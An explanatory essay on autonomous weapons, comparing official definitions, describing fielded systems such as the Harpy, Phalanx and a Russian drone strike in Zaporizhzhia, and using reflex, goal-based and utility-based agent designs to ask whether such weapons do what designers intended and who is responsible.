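# Autonomous Weapons: Whether They Do What Their Designers Intended, and Who Is Responsible

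## Autonomous weapons, the people behind them, and the meanings of responsibility

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Simple versions have existed for decades. Machine learning and small, cheap computers have since increased the range of objects these weapons can recognise. People debating autonomous weapons often ask who should be held responsible for the deaths they cause. The answer depends in part on whether the weapons do what their designers and commanders intended.

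### What counts as an autonomous weapon

*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, after someone has activated it, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) counted twelve official definitions. The American wording may also change, since *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days. But the 2023 definition is short and close to the one the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses.

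In the directive, to "select" a target means to identify an individual target or a specific group of targets for attack. The process can be very simple and need not involve weighing options. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, sensors usually detect features such as heat, movement, shape or speed, and the system selects a target when these features match a stored target profile.

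The directive has no entry for "engage". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes an engagement as a sequence of actions that ends with an attack on the intended target (CNAS, 2021). Soldiers call this sequence a kill chain. In a 2016 ICRC definition, which Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce, selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking means using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying it.

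An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only a target or specific group of targets that an operator has chosen. A semi-autonomous weapon may still track the target, time the shot and steer itself in. The U.S. Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank. A missile that chases a tank an operator has marked is therefore semi-autonomous, while a missile sent to find any tank of that model is autonomous, even if an operator watches and can call off the attack.

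Four systems give an idea of the range.

- **The landmine.** Hellström, in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, a paper of 2012, counts a mine as fully autonomous but low in "autonomous power", his term for the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions an agent can manage on its own. The Pentagon leaves mines outside its directive altogether.
- **The Phalanx.** This machine gun on a rotating base has defended warships against missiles since the 1980s. Its radar estimates the speed and direction of approaching objects, and in automatic mode a computer evaluates them, tracks them and opens fire.
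- **The Harpy.** This Israeli drone is a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds something to dive into. From the early 1990s it could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters, as Just Security notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.
- **A drone with learned target recognition.** In the wreckage of a Russian drone that killed three people in July 2026, Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia computer and readable object-recognition software, according to Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*.

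The designers of a mine decide in advance the one event that will set it off, leaving open only when that happens and to whom. For a camera-guided drone, the designers name a class of target, but no one specifies the features the software uses to recognise it, because those come from training on example images.

### The people in the chain

Many people shape what an autonomous weapon does before it fires. Officials and senior officers commission it by stating what their forces need. Designers specify its behaviour and program it, and if it learns from data, they choose the data and train it. Other people test it, and lawyers review it. In the United States, senior officials must also approve most new types before development and again before fielding. A commander then decides where and why to use the weapon, and an operator activates and perhaps supervises it.

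The designer of an autonomous weapon is rarely one person or even one firm. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, is trying to build an army of ground robots. He expects different companies to make the components, assemble the machines and write the software (Military Times, *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots*, 2026).

A weapon's users, as well as its designers, determine how autonomous it is. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can recognise and track targets on their own, and according to Just Security they could be considered autonomous weapons by some measures. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each attack. The same drone could count as autonomous or not under the Pentagon's definition, depending on what its users permit it to do.

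### What is in use

Most of the public evidence comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine. *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, in Hindustan Times, reports that both sides now routinely use what soldiers call last-mile autonomy. An operator finds and designates a target, and software takes over for the last seconds of the flight, staying locked on if jamming cuts the radio link. By the Pentagon's test this is semi-autonomous, because a person picked the target.

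It is unclear how common this is. In Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), a weapons-technology expert found no reliable count, and judged that drones with AI functions for recognising targets, navigating or homing in were a small percentage of the millions Russia and Ukraine have deployed. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. This is the ministry's own figure, and the rise may have started from a low base. The ministry added that a human decides whether to use the technology.

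The best-documented case that goes further is the strike in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which the New York Times investigated. According to Hindustan Times' account of the findings, Russian operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station 14 km from the front. The drones carried cameras but no antennas to contact an operator. As one drone approached, its software selected a target, most likely the propane tanks it had been trained to recognise. But the drone missed and hit an apartment building, where its explosion killed three people who had taken shelter. Its computer was not encrypted, so specialists could open the files. They found pictures of the terrain for navigation and code that specified what kind of object to attack.

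Sources differ on whether this was an autonomous weapon. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) treats it as one, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, describes an experimental AI system that guided the drone entirely. The expert in Salon calls the strike a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting, since people selected the petrol station and software picked only the final aim point. These accounts agree that software chose what the drone would fly at, but differ over what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, operators chose it, and the drone looks semi-autonomous. If the petrol station only marked where to search, and the drone had to find an object it classed as a propane tank, then it meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The second reading fits the code in the wreckage better, though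 the wreckage cannot show how the operators described their task.

For other systems, there is more evidence of what they can do than of what they have done. Ukrainian analysts who took apart Russia's V2U drone found an onboard computer suited to selecting targets, and variants recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment that would suggest operator control. These findings make autonomous use likely, but they do not document a particular autonomous strike.

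Developers' statements are weaker evidence, and they differ on whether drones have attacked people autonomously. Шподарева (2026) reports in *Без оператора і без зв’язку* ("Without an operator and without a link") that Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist that fully autonomous drones may have killed people in a battlefield trial about two years earlier. This is one developer's account of his own field. STM, the Turkish maker of the Kargu-2 drone, has the opposite interest. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report that the Kargu-2 attacked people autonomously in Libya, which STM disputes.

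Some of what the press describes does not yet exist. The ground robots now in Ukrainian service almost always have a human at the controls, and the humanoid robots in Fedorov's presentation are a goal, according to Military Times. The United States plans an Autonomous Warfare Command that would reach initial capability by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). It is less clear whether American forces already field offensive autonomous weapons. Just Security found no report that they do and no official denial, and *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies its directive on these weapons.

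Ukrainian specialists told UNN in *Without GPS and constant communication* that it was too early to talk of fully autonomous weapons. But one of them described an operator guiding a drone to an area, where the drone searches for the target and identifies it on its own. The Pentagon would call that drone autonomous if nobody had selected the target beforehand, so some of the disagreement about whether autonomous weapons already exist is about what "autonomous" means.

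### Four senses of "responsible"

"Who is responsible for the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia?" can mean several things. Hellström distinguishes moral responsibility from role and legal responsibility, but warns that they overlap. He treats causal responsibility as one part of moral responsibility.

People and things are causally responsible for an outcome if they helped bring it about, whether or not they deserve blame. Many were causally responsible in the Zaporizhzhia case, including the operators who launched the drone, the programmers who trained its software, the drone itself, and the makers of a minicomputer that is sold to students and start-ups and starts at $249.

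Role responsibility comes with a job. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that Pentagon guidance that took effect in September 2026 keeps developers fully accountable for the security, functionality and integrity of code that AI tools generate for them. Developers have this duty before any fault occurs, whether a person or an AI tool wrote the code.

Legal responsibility consists of the consequences the law attaches to an act or a position, such as punishment or a duty to pay compensation. It does not always require a mind, since people can sue a company.

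A person is morally responsible for something when it is fitting to blame or praise them for it. Someone can be responsible in another sense without deserving blame. A manufacturer may owe damages for a defect that no amount of care could have revealed, and an officer may have to answer for a unit's mistake after doing everything right. So when philosophers claim that nobody is responsible for what an autonomous weapon did, they usually mean that nobody deserves the blame. A state could still owe the victims compensation.

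Two conditions for moral responsibility go back to Aristotle. In Hellström's summary, Aristotle held that only agents capable of making decisions can be responsible, and that they are responsible for what they do voluntarily. To be voluntary, he held, an action must originate in the agent, and the agent must be aware of what it is doing. Later writers usually call these the control condition and the knowledge condition.

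Autonomous weapons complicate both, starting with control. An operator who launches a drone without a radio link cannot call it back, so their only control is the earlier choice of weapon, place and time. The programmers control the drone's training but may have no influence over where anyone sends it. Each person therefore has some control beforehand, but nobody has any at the moment of the strike.

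People along the chain also have incomplete knowledge of the system. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that in machine learning the programmer does not know which patterns in the data the system has used. People may also lack more basic information. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed ten officials who were building AI weapons and tools for the Pentagon, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, since the Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage.

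Ignorance does not always excuse people, because responsibility depends on what they could reasonably have found out as well as what they knew. We blame a driver who never had the brakes checked, even though the driver did not know they would fail. The same holds for a designer who skipped a test or a commander who never asked what the weapon could mistake for a target.

### Intending and foreseeing

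A person can know that an outcome will follow and still not intend it. We intend what we aim at, either for its own sake or as a means to something else, and merely foresee the other effects we expect. A rough test is whether the plan would have failed if the outcome had not occurred. A commander who orders the destruction of a bridge may expect the blast to break windows nearby. The plan would still succeed if the windows held, so the commander foresees the broken windows but does not intend them.

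Many moral traditions judge intended harm more severely than foreseen harm, while consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, tend to reject the distinction. On either view, someone who foresees a harm and goes ahead can be held responsible for it, because they had both control and knowledge. They may still be able to justify the act, but they cannot deny their part in the harm.

The distinction matters here because people can often foresee that a weapon will make errors without being able to foresee each one. Suppose tests show that a drone's software mistakes a tractor for a military truck once in a thousand sightings. The people who field the drone don't intend to hit a farmer and don't know which farmer it will hit, but anyone who has read the test report can expect it to hit one after enough flights.

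The U.S. Department of Defense comes close to acknowledging this. It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. It asks its staff to reduce the probability and consequences of such engagements to "acceptable levels", and adds that this does not mean removing the risk by never attacking. So the department foresees some unintended engagements and accepts a certain number of them. The definition also refers only to the intentions of commanders and operators and doesn't mention those of the designers, although by the time of the attack the designers' work determines what the weapon will treat as a target.

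If an autonomous weapon only carries out human intentions, the people who had those intentions answer for what it does, however far away they were when it struck. But who answers for an action that none of them intended and perhaps none of them foresaw?

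## Reflex, goal-based and utility-based agents

Whether an autonomous weapon does what its designers intended, and who is responsible, depends partly on how much the designers had decided before the attack. That varies with how the weapon's software turns what it senses into action. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig sorted such software into types in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Recent papers such as *AI Agents* (2025) and *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) still use their scheme. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) applied it to weapons, first in a primer, *Mapping development autonomy in weapon systems*, and then in a longer report, *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017).

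An agent, in this sense, is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, whether or not it has a mind. Russell and Norvig allow that a pocket calculator would qualify, though they see little use in calling it an agent. A designer could in principle specify an agent with a table that lists the right action for every possible history of inputs, but the table would be far too big. For chess alone, Russell and Norvig estimate at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. Designers therefore write a much shorter program that works out the action, and the types of agent differ in what this program contains.

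An invented example shows how these agents differ. An army sends a loitering munition to silence enemy radars in a marked area, and the munition detects an emitter there. Based on the signal, there is a 0.9 probability that the emitter is military and a 0.1 probability that it is civilian, such as a weather radar.

### Reflex agents

A simple reflex agent reacts only to what it senses at that moment. Its program reduces the raw input to a short description, finds the first rule whose condition fits, and carries out that rule's action. A driving program might contain the rule "if the car in front is braking, brake". SIPRI gives a rule of the same form for a landmine, which detonates if the weight on it is between X and Y kilograms.

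For the reflex version of the munition, the designers store the signal patterns, or signatures, of enemy radars and write one rule: if a signal from inside the marked area matches a stored signature, dive on its source. The emitter's signal matches, so the munition dives. The one-in-ten chance of hitting a weather radar makes no difference, because the rule doesn't include it. The designers have fixed the response, and the machine only has to detect whether the condition holds.

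Such rules work only when the current input contains everything the decision needs. A radar crew that suspects an attack can switch off its transmitter, which leaves a simple reflex munition with nothing to react to. A model-based reflex agent copes better because it keeps an estimate of things it can't currently sense. It updates the estimate using what Russell and Norvig call a model, which is information about how the world changes by itself and how the agent's own actions change it. The munition could store the signal's origin, calculate how far a truck-mounted radar might have driven since, and search within that distance. The designers have still written the response in advance, but the rule now applies to the program's estimate of the world.

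### Goal-based agents

The designers of a goal-based agent specify the goal and leave the program to work out how to achieve it. The program uses its model to predict the result of an action or sequence of actions, and searches until it finds a plan whose predicted result satisfies the goal.

Russell and Norvig regard pursuing a goal as fundamentally different from following rules, because the program has to represent the future. A goal-based program is also more flexible. If someone gives a goal-based driving program a new destination, it finds a new route, whereas a reflex program would need new rules for when to turn and when to go straight. If it starts to rain, the goal-based program can revise its estimate of how well the brakes work, and every decision that depends on braking changes accordingly.

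In the example, this flexibility is dangerous. Suppose G is "the radar is silent". Diving on the antenna satisfies G, but so does destroying a generator next to it or, if the radar runs on mains electricity, the power station that supplies it. The power station also supplies a hospital. G doesn't include the hospital, so the program has no basis for ranking an attack on the power station below the other plans, and will carry it out if its search finds it first.

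The designers can add conditions to G, such as "and the hospital keeps its power", but they have to think of each one. Uncertainty is harder to handle. Russell and Norvig call goals a "crude binary distinction", since an outcome either satisfies a goal or does not. If the designers require a guarantee that no attack will hit a civilian object, the munition can never attack this emitter, because a 0.1 chance of error remains. If they ask only for the best chance of destroying an enemy radar, the munition always attacks. The lecture slides *Decisions under Uncertainty* treat a simple goal as a score of 1 for every outcome that satisfies it. If all other outcomes score 0, firing has an expected score of 0.9 and holding fire has 0, so the munition attacks. Firing would still score higher if the probability of a military target were 0.01.

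### Utility-based agents

A utility-based agent can handle both conflicting aims and uncertain results. Its designers give every kind of outcome a score, called its utility. For each action it could take, the program lists the possible outcomes, estimates how probable each one is on the evidence, multiplies each probability by the outcome's score and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total. UMass' *Making Simple Decisions* (2011), a set of lecture slides, gives this total, the expected utility, as a formula that in slightly simpler notation reads:

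EU(a | e) = Σₛ P(s | a, e) × U(s)

Here a is an action, e is the evidence and s is a possible outcome. P(s | a, e) is the probability that the action leads to that outcome, given the evidence, and U(s) is the outcome's score.

Suppose the munition's designers give +10 to a military hit, −100 to a civilian hit and 0 to holding fire. To keep the sum simple, assume the munition never misses. The expected utility of firing is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = 9 − 10 = −1. Holding fire scores 0, which is higher, so the munition holds fire.

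The same scores also tell us how sure the program must be before it fires. If p is the probability that the emitter is military, firing beats holding when 10p − 100(1 − p) is greater than 0. That works out as p greater than 100/110, or about 0.909. Other scores give other thresholds:

| Military hit | Civilian hit | Holding fire | Expected utility of firing at p = 0.9 | Fires when p is above | At p = 0.9 the munition |
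|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | −100 | 0 | −1 | 0.909 | holds |
| +10 | −50 | 0 | +4 | 0.833 | fires |
| +10 | −100 | −5 | −1 | 0.864 | fires |

In the last row, the designers have given holding fire a negative score, perhaps because a radar left working could guide a missile towards a friendly aircraft. Firing still has a negative score, but holding fire now scores even lower.

The designers of a utility-based agent fix the trade-offs, and the machine estimates the probabilities and finds the action that scores best. The estimates can matter as much as the scores. With the scores in the first row, a program that estimated the probability at 0.92 instead of 0.90 would get +1.2 for firing and would attack.

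### The moral judgement in the score

The emitter, the signal and the weather radar are the same in the first two rows of the table. The munition holds in one case and fires in the other because the designers chose a different number for a civilian hit. That number is a moral judgement about how many military hits are worth one civilian hit. In attacks made right at the threshold, the designers accept one civilian hit for every ten military hits if they choose −100, and one for every five if they choose −50.

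The UMass slides note that multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the agent's choices unchanged, so only the relative gaps between scores matter. A munition that scores a civilian hit at −1,000, a military hit at +100 and holding fire at 0 therefore behaves identically to one that scores them at −100, +10 and 0, though the designer of the first may look stricter.

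Designers can't entirely avoid this judgement by building a reflex weapon, because somebody has to decide how close a match must be before the rule applies. If they set the rule to fire whenever the match implies at least a 0.9 probability of a military radar, they have treated a civilian hit as nine times as bad as a military hit is good, even if nobody calculated that ratio. A goal-based weapon with a minimum probability of 0.95 implies a ratio of 19 to 1. In a utility-based design, the ratio is written down, so a lawyer or a commander can question it before the weapon flies. The designers might also leave the ratio for the commander to set, in which case the commander makes the judgement.

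Some people would reject scoring outcomes at all. The proportionality rule in the law of war forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. SIPRI considers it debatable whether that rule could, or should, ever be put in a form that a computer can reason with. The example supports this doubt, because a single score for "civilian hit" covers both an unmanned weather radar and a crowded control tower, and the value of destroying a radar depends on what else is happening that day. More categories would help, but someone would have to score each of them in advance.

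A designer who thinks no military gain can justify hitting a civilian object would have to make the score for a civilian hit unlimited. Because p never reaches 1, the munition would then never fire, which may be the right result for someone who holds this view. A designer who wants the munition to fire at all has to accept some risk to civilians and give a civilian hit a finite score.

### Learning

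In the agents described so far, the designers write every rule, model and score by hand. Agents of all these types can learn any of them instead. Russell and Norvig divide a learning agent into four parts. The performance element chooses actions, and it makes up the whole of the earlier agents. A critic compares the results with a fixed standard, and a learning element uses this feedback to change the performance element. A problem generator proposes actions that may be poor in themselves but could yield useful experience, such as a self-driving taxi testing its brakes on different road surfaces.

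Training on recorded signals could determine what counts as a match in the reflex munition. Training could also improve the model that the goal-based munition uses to predict what happens when a generator fails, or supply the utility-based munition's estimate of 0.9. A weapon that learns therefore does not necessarily plan. For example, a drone may use a large neural network to recognise vehicles and still follow a single rule about what to do when it sees one.

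An agent can also learn its scores. Russell and Norvig imagine a taxi that gets no tips from passengers it has shaken about, and so learns to give violent manoeuvres a low score. If designers trained a munition on commanders' past decisions to fire or hold, the program might learn to score a civilian hit at something like −100 without anyone having entered that number. The designers would still have chosen whose decisions it learned from and the standard that defines success. Russell and Norvig say this standard must stay outside the agent so that the agent cannot alter it to suit its own behaviour.

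The timing of the learning also matters. A munition that kept experimenting in use, as the problem generator is meant to make it do, might attack emitters it was unsure about to find out what they were. Designers therefore have a strong reason to confine such learning to recordings and simulations, and to switch it off before the weapon enters service.

### Situations nobody foresaw

Adam Elkus, in War on the Rocks' *Secret Agent Man*, writes that a utility-based program may calculate that the best way to reach its goal is something its users don't want. A weapon designer worried about this could try to script everything, so that the program never makes a decision the designer did not anticipate. But Elkus thinks a scripted program might produce even worse results in a situation its designer failed to anticipate.

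If the munition's estimate of p improves the longer it circles, and holding fire scores 0, the utility-based version may keep waiting for a better estimate while the radar guides a missile towards the aircraft the munition was supposed to protect. Waiting would still be the best action by its own scores. If friendly troops had captured an enemy radar and switched it on, the scripted version would find a match and dive on them. The utility-based version could hold fire if its model included the positions of friendly troops, because that information would lower the probability that the radar was still in enemy hands.

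The second case also shows a weakness in the argument, because the utility-based munition attacks friendly troops too if nobody put them in the model. SIPRI says systems that weigh consequences can handle scenarios nobody could foresee at the design stage, but warns that every model simplifies the world and may omit the case that arises. Elkus says only that scripts might do worse, and he gives no example of a scripted weapon that did. His comparison gives designers a good reason not to treat a script as safe simply because they wrote every line of it, but it doesn't establish which design is safer. That will depend on how often surprises occur and how much of the world the model covers.

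*Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War* (Zárdai, 2023) also distinguishes autonomous agents from ordinary automated machines, defining them by the objectives they pursue rather than their behaviour. This fits goal-based and utility-based agents, whose designers specify what to achieve or what to value, but not a landmine, which has a fixed behaviour and no represented objective. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon is broader in this respect, because it does not depend on how the machine reaches its decision.

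Zárdai adds that even the designers often struggle to predict what such an agent will do. But SIPRI stresses that flexible behaviour need not be unpredictable, since control systems do only what people have programmed them to do. That is, the same program with the same inputs gives the same output, unless its designers have built in random choices, which SIPRI says they rarely do in weapons. The two claims are compatible, because designers may not know beforehand which inputs the program will receive.

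This problem is more serious when the machine has more options. Zárdai sees no real problem with industrial robots or chess programs, whose goals are repetitive and whose means are limited. A munition has few ways to behave unexpectedly if it can only dive on a matching emitter, and more if it can choose between the antenna, the generator and the power station.

### Where real weapons fit

Any of these types can be an autonomous weapon, and neither the Pentagon's definition nor the base definition in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) requires a particular one. It is harder to tell which type a given weapon is, because manufacturers advertise what their weapons do and seldom publish the programs. Outward behaviour is a poor guide because, as Elkus points out, a robot's behaviour can seem sophisticated when it only combines simple, hardcoded reactions.

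SIPRI classifies the landmine as a simple reflex agent. It places the Meteor, a European air-to-air missile, among the systems that weigh consequences, because the missile's homing function looks for the quickest and most energy-efficient route to its target. But people choose the target in advance, and the missile optimises only its flight.

The Harpy is the real counterpart of the example. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), says it can be launched without prior intelligence on the target's location, and IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls it "fully autonomous". Yet SIPRI groups it with munitions that identify targets by comparing them with pre-programmed signatures, which suggests that its decision to attack is close to a reflex. A weapon can need very little from its operator even when its designers have fixed almost everything about its response. Ship defences such as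 the Phalanx are probably model-based reflex agents, since they track an incoming object over time and open fire when it meets set criteria.

Many modern weapons mix the types. The American AGM-88E missile, which homes in on radars, is a well-documented case. Larratt (2009), in *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile (AARGM)*, a briefing by the company that then made it, sets out how it works:

1. Before the flight, planners load a file that describes the target. They also enter geographic settings that reflect the rules of engagement, including zones the missile must avoid hitting.
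2. After launch, a passive seeker follows the radar's own emissions.
3. Closer in, a second seeker sends out radar pulses and searches for the target itself, so switching off the transmitter no longer protects the crew.
4. The software combines both seekers with satellite navigation to estimate the target's position.

The missile's stored description works like the condition of a reflex rule, its combined estimate is an internal model, and its guidance pursues a goal within limits people set beforehand. Detection and targeting can begin while the missile is still attached to the aircraft, so in many uses the crew will have picked the target. In those cases, the missile is semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's test.

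In August 2008 the developers fired an Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile at an air-defence unit that shut down its radar, with civilian structures and vehicles nearby. Larratt reports that the missile hit the unit directly and did not attack the civilian structures. This single test, described by the manufacturer, is evidence that the design can work, but not much evidence of how reliably it works. Northrop Grumman's *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile* (2023), a data sheet from the current manufacturer, also presents control over the impact zone as the way to prevent collateral damage.

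These limits are fixed boundaries. Neither company describes software that scores a civilian hit against a military one, nor does IAI. On these makers' public evidence, the utility-based munition with its +10 and −100 remains hypothetical. Military researchers have proposed something closer to it for software that defends computer networks. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018) calls for an agent with an internal model, a goal and a performance measure or utility function.

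A weapon's type can also depend on which of its sensors is in use. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises a smaller munition with a radar seeker and a camera that can automatically search for and attack targets whether or not they emit signals. Lappin's *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* describes the camera guidance as keeping a person in the loop. If both accounts are right, the munition could follow a signature rule when it attacks a radar and an operator's choice when it attacks a parked truck.

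The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia seems to combine learning with a reflex. Files in its wreckage suggest that the designers fixed the response by hand, while training determined what would trigger it. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, warns that AI, more complex target recognition and cooperating swarms have made it harder to understand what might trigger an attack.

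## Independence from the operator and independence from the programmer

Nobody could direct the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia once it was in the air, and no programmer had written down the patterns it used to recognise targets. People call weapons autonomous for either reason, but a weapon can be independent of its operator without being independent of its programmers, or the reverse.

Most military definitions of autonomy concern independence from the operator. The Pentagon's depends on whether an operator still has to intervene after activation. MCDC's *Policy Guidance Autonomy in Defence Systems*, which a group of allied militaries drew up in 2013 and 2014, likewise describes autonomy by how much a human controller oversees the system.

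Russell and Norvig use "autonomy" differently. In *Intelligent Agents* they say an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it has perceived. They illustrate this with insects, where evolution takes the designer's place. A dung beetle plugs its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away on the way there, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. A female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow and goes inside for a last check. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches while she is inside, she goes back to dragging it, and she will repeat this dozens of times without changing her plan. Nobody is steering the beetle or the wasp, but evolution settled their behaviour in advance and they can't learn that it is failing.

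Like the beetle, a landmine is completely independent of its operator but not at all independent of its programmer. Once someone has laid it, it needs no operator. But its designers chose the weight that sets it off, and nothing that happens afterwards can change that, so a mine that has lain for years in a field where only farmers walk will still explode when a farmer steps on it.

A weapon can also depend heavily on its operator yet be partly independent of its programmer. Suppose a drone's neural network has learned from data to identify vehicles, but the drone attacks one only when an operator approves. The operator's approval is a safeguard, but it doesn't show which patterns the network is using.

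Separating the two kinds of independence helps with a puzzle that Hellström raises. He quotes Stan Franklin and Art Graesser's definition, under which an autonomous agent senses and acts on its environment "in pursuit of its own agenda". Franklin and Graesser noticed that a thermostat qualifies, and Hellström adds the landmine. He then considers the objection that a mine explodes because of its constructor's agenda and not its own, and finds it hard to say what "own agenda" means without equally human ideas such as free will. Both sides are partly right, because nobody operates the mine but the agenda is still its constructor's.

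### From automatic to adapting

Taddeo and Blanchard class the landmine as an automatic agent, not an autonomous one. An automatic agent has no goal and only reacts to a trigger, while an automated agent works towards a goal and adjusts its actions according to feedback. An autonomous agent can change its own internal states without another agent directly intervening, and an adapting agent can also change the rules that govern those states.

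An agent's internal state is its configuration at a given moment. For the radar-hunting munition, this would include its current estimate of the radar's location. When the munition widens its search for a silent radar as time passes, its state changes without any new signal. If it also found that radar trucks drive faster than its designers assumed, and revised the speed in its calculation, it would be changing a rule.

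Taddeo and Blanchard base this scheme on two older tests. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone require four things of an autonomous agent:

- Its behaviour tends towards certain results because of something inside it, which may come from design, evolution or learning.
- It perceives and interprets its surroundings, and so receives information and not merely a force.
- It selects which stimuli to respond to.
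- It has internal states that develop by principles of their own and affect what it does.

A pressure mine fails the second requirement almost literally, since all it gets from the world is a push.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders have a shorter test with three criteria. An agent is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other, autonomous if it can change state without directly responding to an interaction, and adaptable if interactions can change the rules by which it moves from one state to another. Adaptability is therefore close to what Russell and Norvig call autonomy, while a machine can be autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense even if programmers wrote all its rules.

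Taddeo and Blanchard follow Floridi and Sanders in holding that rule-based and learning systems can both be autonomous. They define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can at least change its own internal states to achieve a goal in a changing environment, without direct intervention by another agent. It may also be able to change its transition rules. People deploy it to use physical force, and it can "identify, select or attack the target" without another agent intervening.

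The words "or" and "agent" make this definition differ from the Pentagon's. Because of the "or", a missile that homes in on a tank an operator has marked could count as an autonomous weapon, although Taddeo and Blanchard elsewhere approve of the American category of semi-autonomous weapons. The other "agent" can be a machine, so if a mothership aircraft picked the targets for a group of small drones, the drones would not be selecting targets independently, even with no human involved.

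The lower boundary is also less clear than the landmine example suggests. Some sea mines respond to a ship's sound or magnetism, let a set number of ships pass, and switch themselves off after a certain time. Such a mine receives information and changes state on its own timer, yet it is hardly less automatic than a landmine. Taddeo and Blanchard could reply that it has no goal, but then their definition depends on when a mechanism counts as having one. The ICRC and the British defence ministry have said there is no clear line between automated and autonomous systems. Taddeo and Blanchard answer that the line is quite clear in computer science. That is true for elaborate software, but the sea mine suggests that the ICRC and the ministry are right about simple weapons.

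### Control without intervention

Taddeo and Blanchard argue that a weapon can be fully autonomous and still be under human control. Intervening means acting while the weapon is carrying out its task, but people can also control it beforehand by deciding where to send it and which tasks to delegate to it. They can also supervise it, as with the American category of weapons that need no input but that an operator can override.

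Hellström notes that the Phalanx, a ship-defence gun, can fire on its own only inside a predefined "kill box" where civilians are not allowed. Nobody has to approve a shot, but people have decided where the gun can fire, which greatly simplifies the problem of telling civilians from fighters.

Taddeo and Blanchard think that defining autonomy as the absence of control merges a technical question, how much a machine can do alone, with a moral one, how much people should let it do alone. The first depends on engineering, but people have to decide the second however capable the machine becomes. If autonomy did mean the absence of control, a government would have to choose between giving up control and banning autonomous weapons.

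They show that autonomy and control are compatible, but not that people will have enough control in a given case. Hellström expects kill boxes to have limited value for robots that move freely and meet situations nobody has seen before. People controlled the Zaporizhzhia drone only until launch.

### What governments have meant

The official definitions that Taddeo and Blanchard collected differ partly because they concern different kinds of independence. NATO's 2020 glossary defines an automated system as one that follows predetermined rules to a predictable outcome. An autonomous system pursues "desired goals" within set parameters, using acquired knowledge and following an "optimal but potentially unpredictable course of action". The glossary does not mention an operator, and its distinction roughly separates reflex agents from agents that plan. Taddeo and Blanchard object that it doesn't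 specify whose goals it means. It also doesn't cover a neural network that reacts to an image without planning, because such a network neither pursues a goal nor follows rules that anyone wrote.

The 2020 entry may no longer be current. The NATO Standardization Office's *AAP-06(2019)* states that NATO's agreed terms change constantly and refers readers to an online database, NATOTerm, for the latest wording. In a summary of its plans for autonomous systems, NATO still lists a shared characterisation of these systems as one of its goals.

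Britain set a much higher bar. In 2017, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* reserved "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction". It called the Phalanx merely "automated". Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a House of Lords committee in April 2023, repeated the criticisms that this bar might be impossible to reach and that other states used quite different definitions. Taddeo and Blanchard thought in 2022 that AI systems were very unlikely to gain the understanding Britain required. That is less certain now that language models can turn loosely worded instructions into plans, though people still dispute whether this is understanding.

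A government that counts only weapons that understand intent as autonomous can truthfully say it has none, and still build weapons that choose their own targets. Watts quotes British air doctrine of November 2022 as stating that the UK has no armed autonomous aircraft and no intention of developing them. How much that rules out depends on the meaning of "autonomous", and the official meaning has since become unclear.

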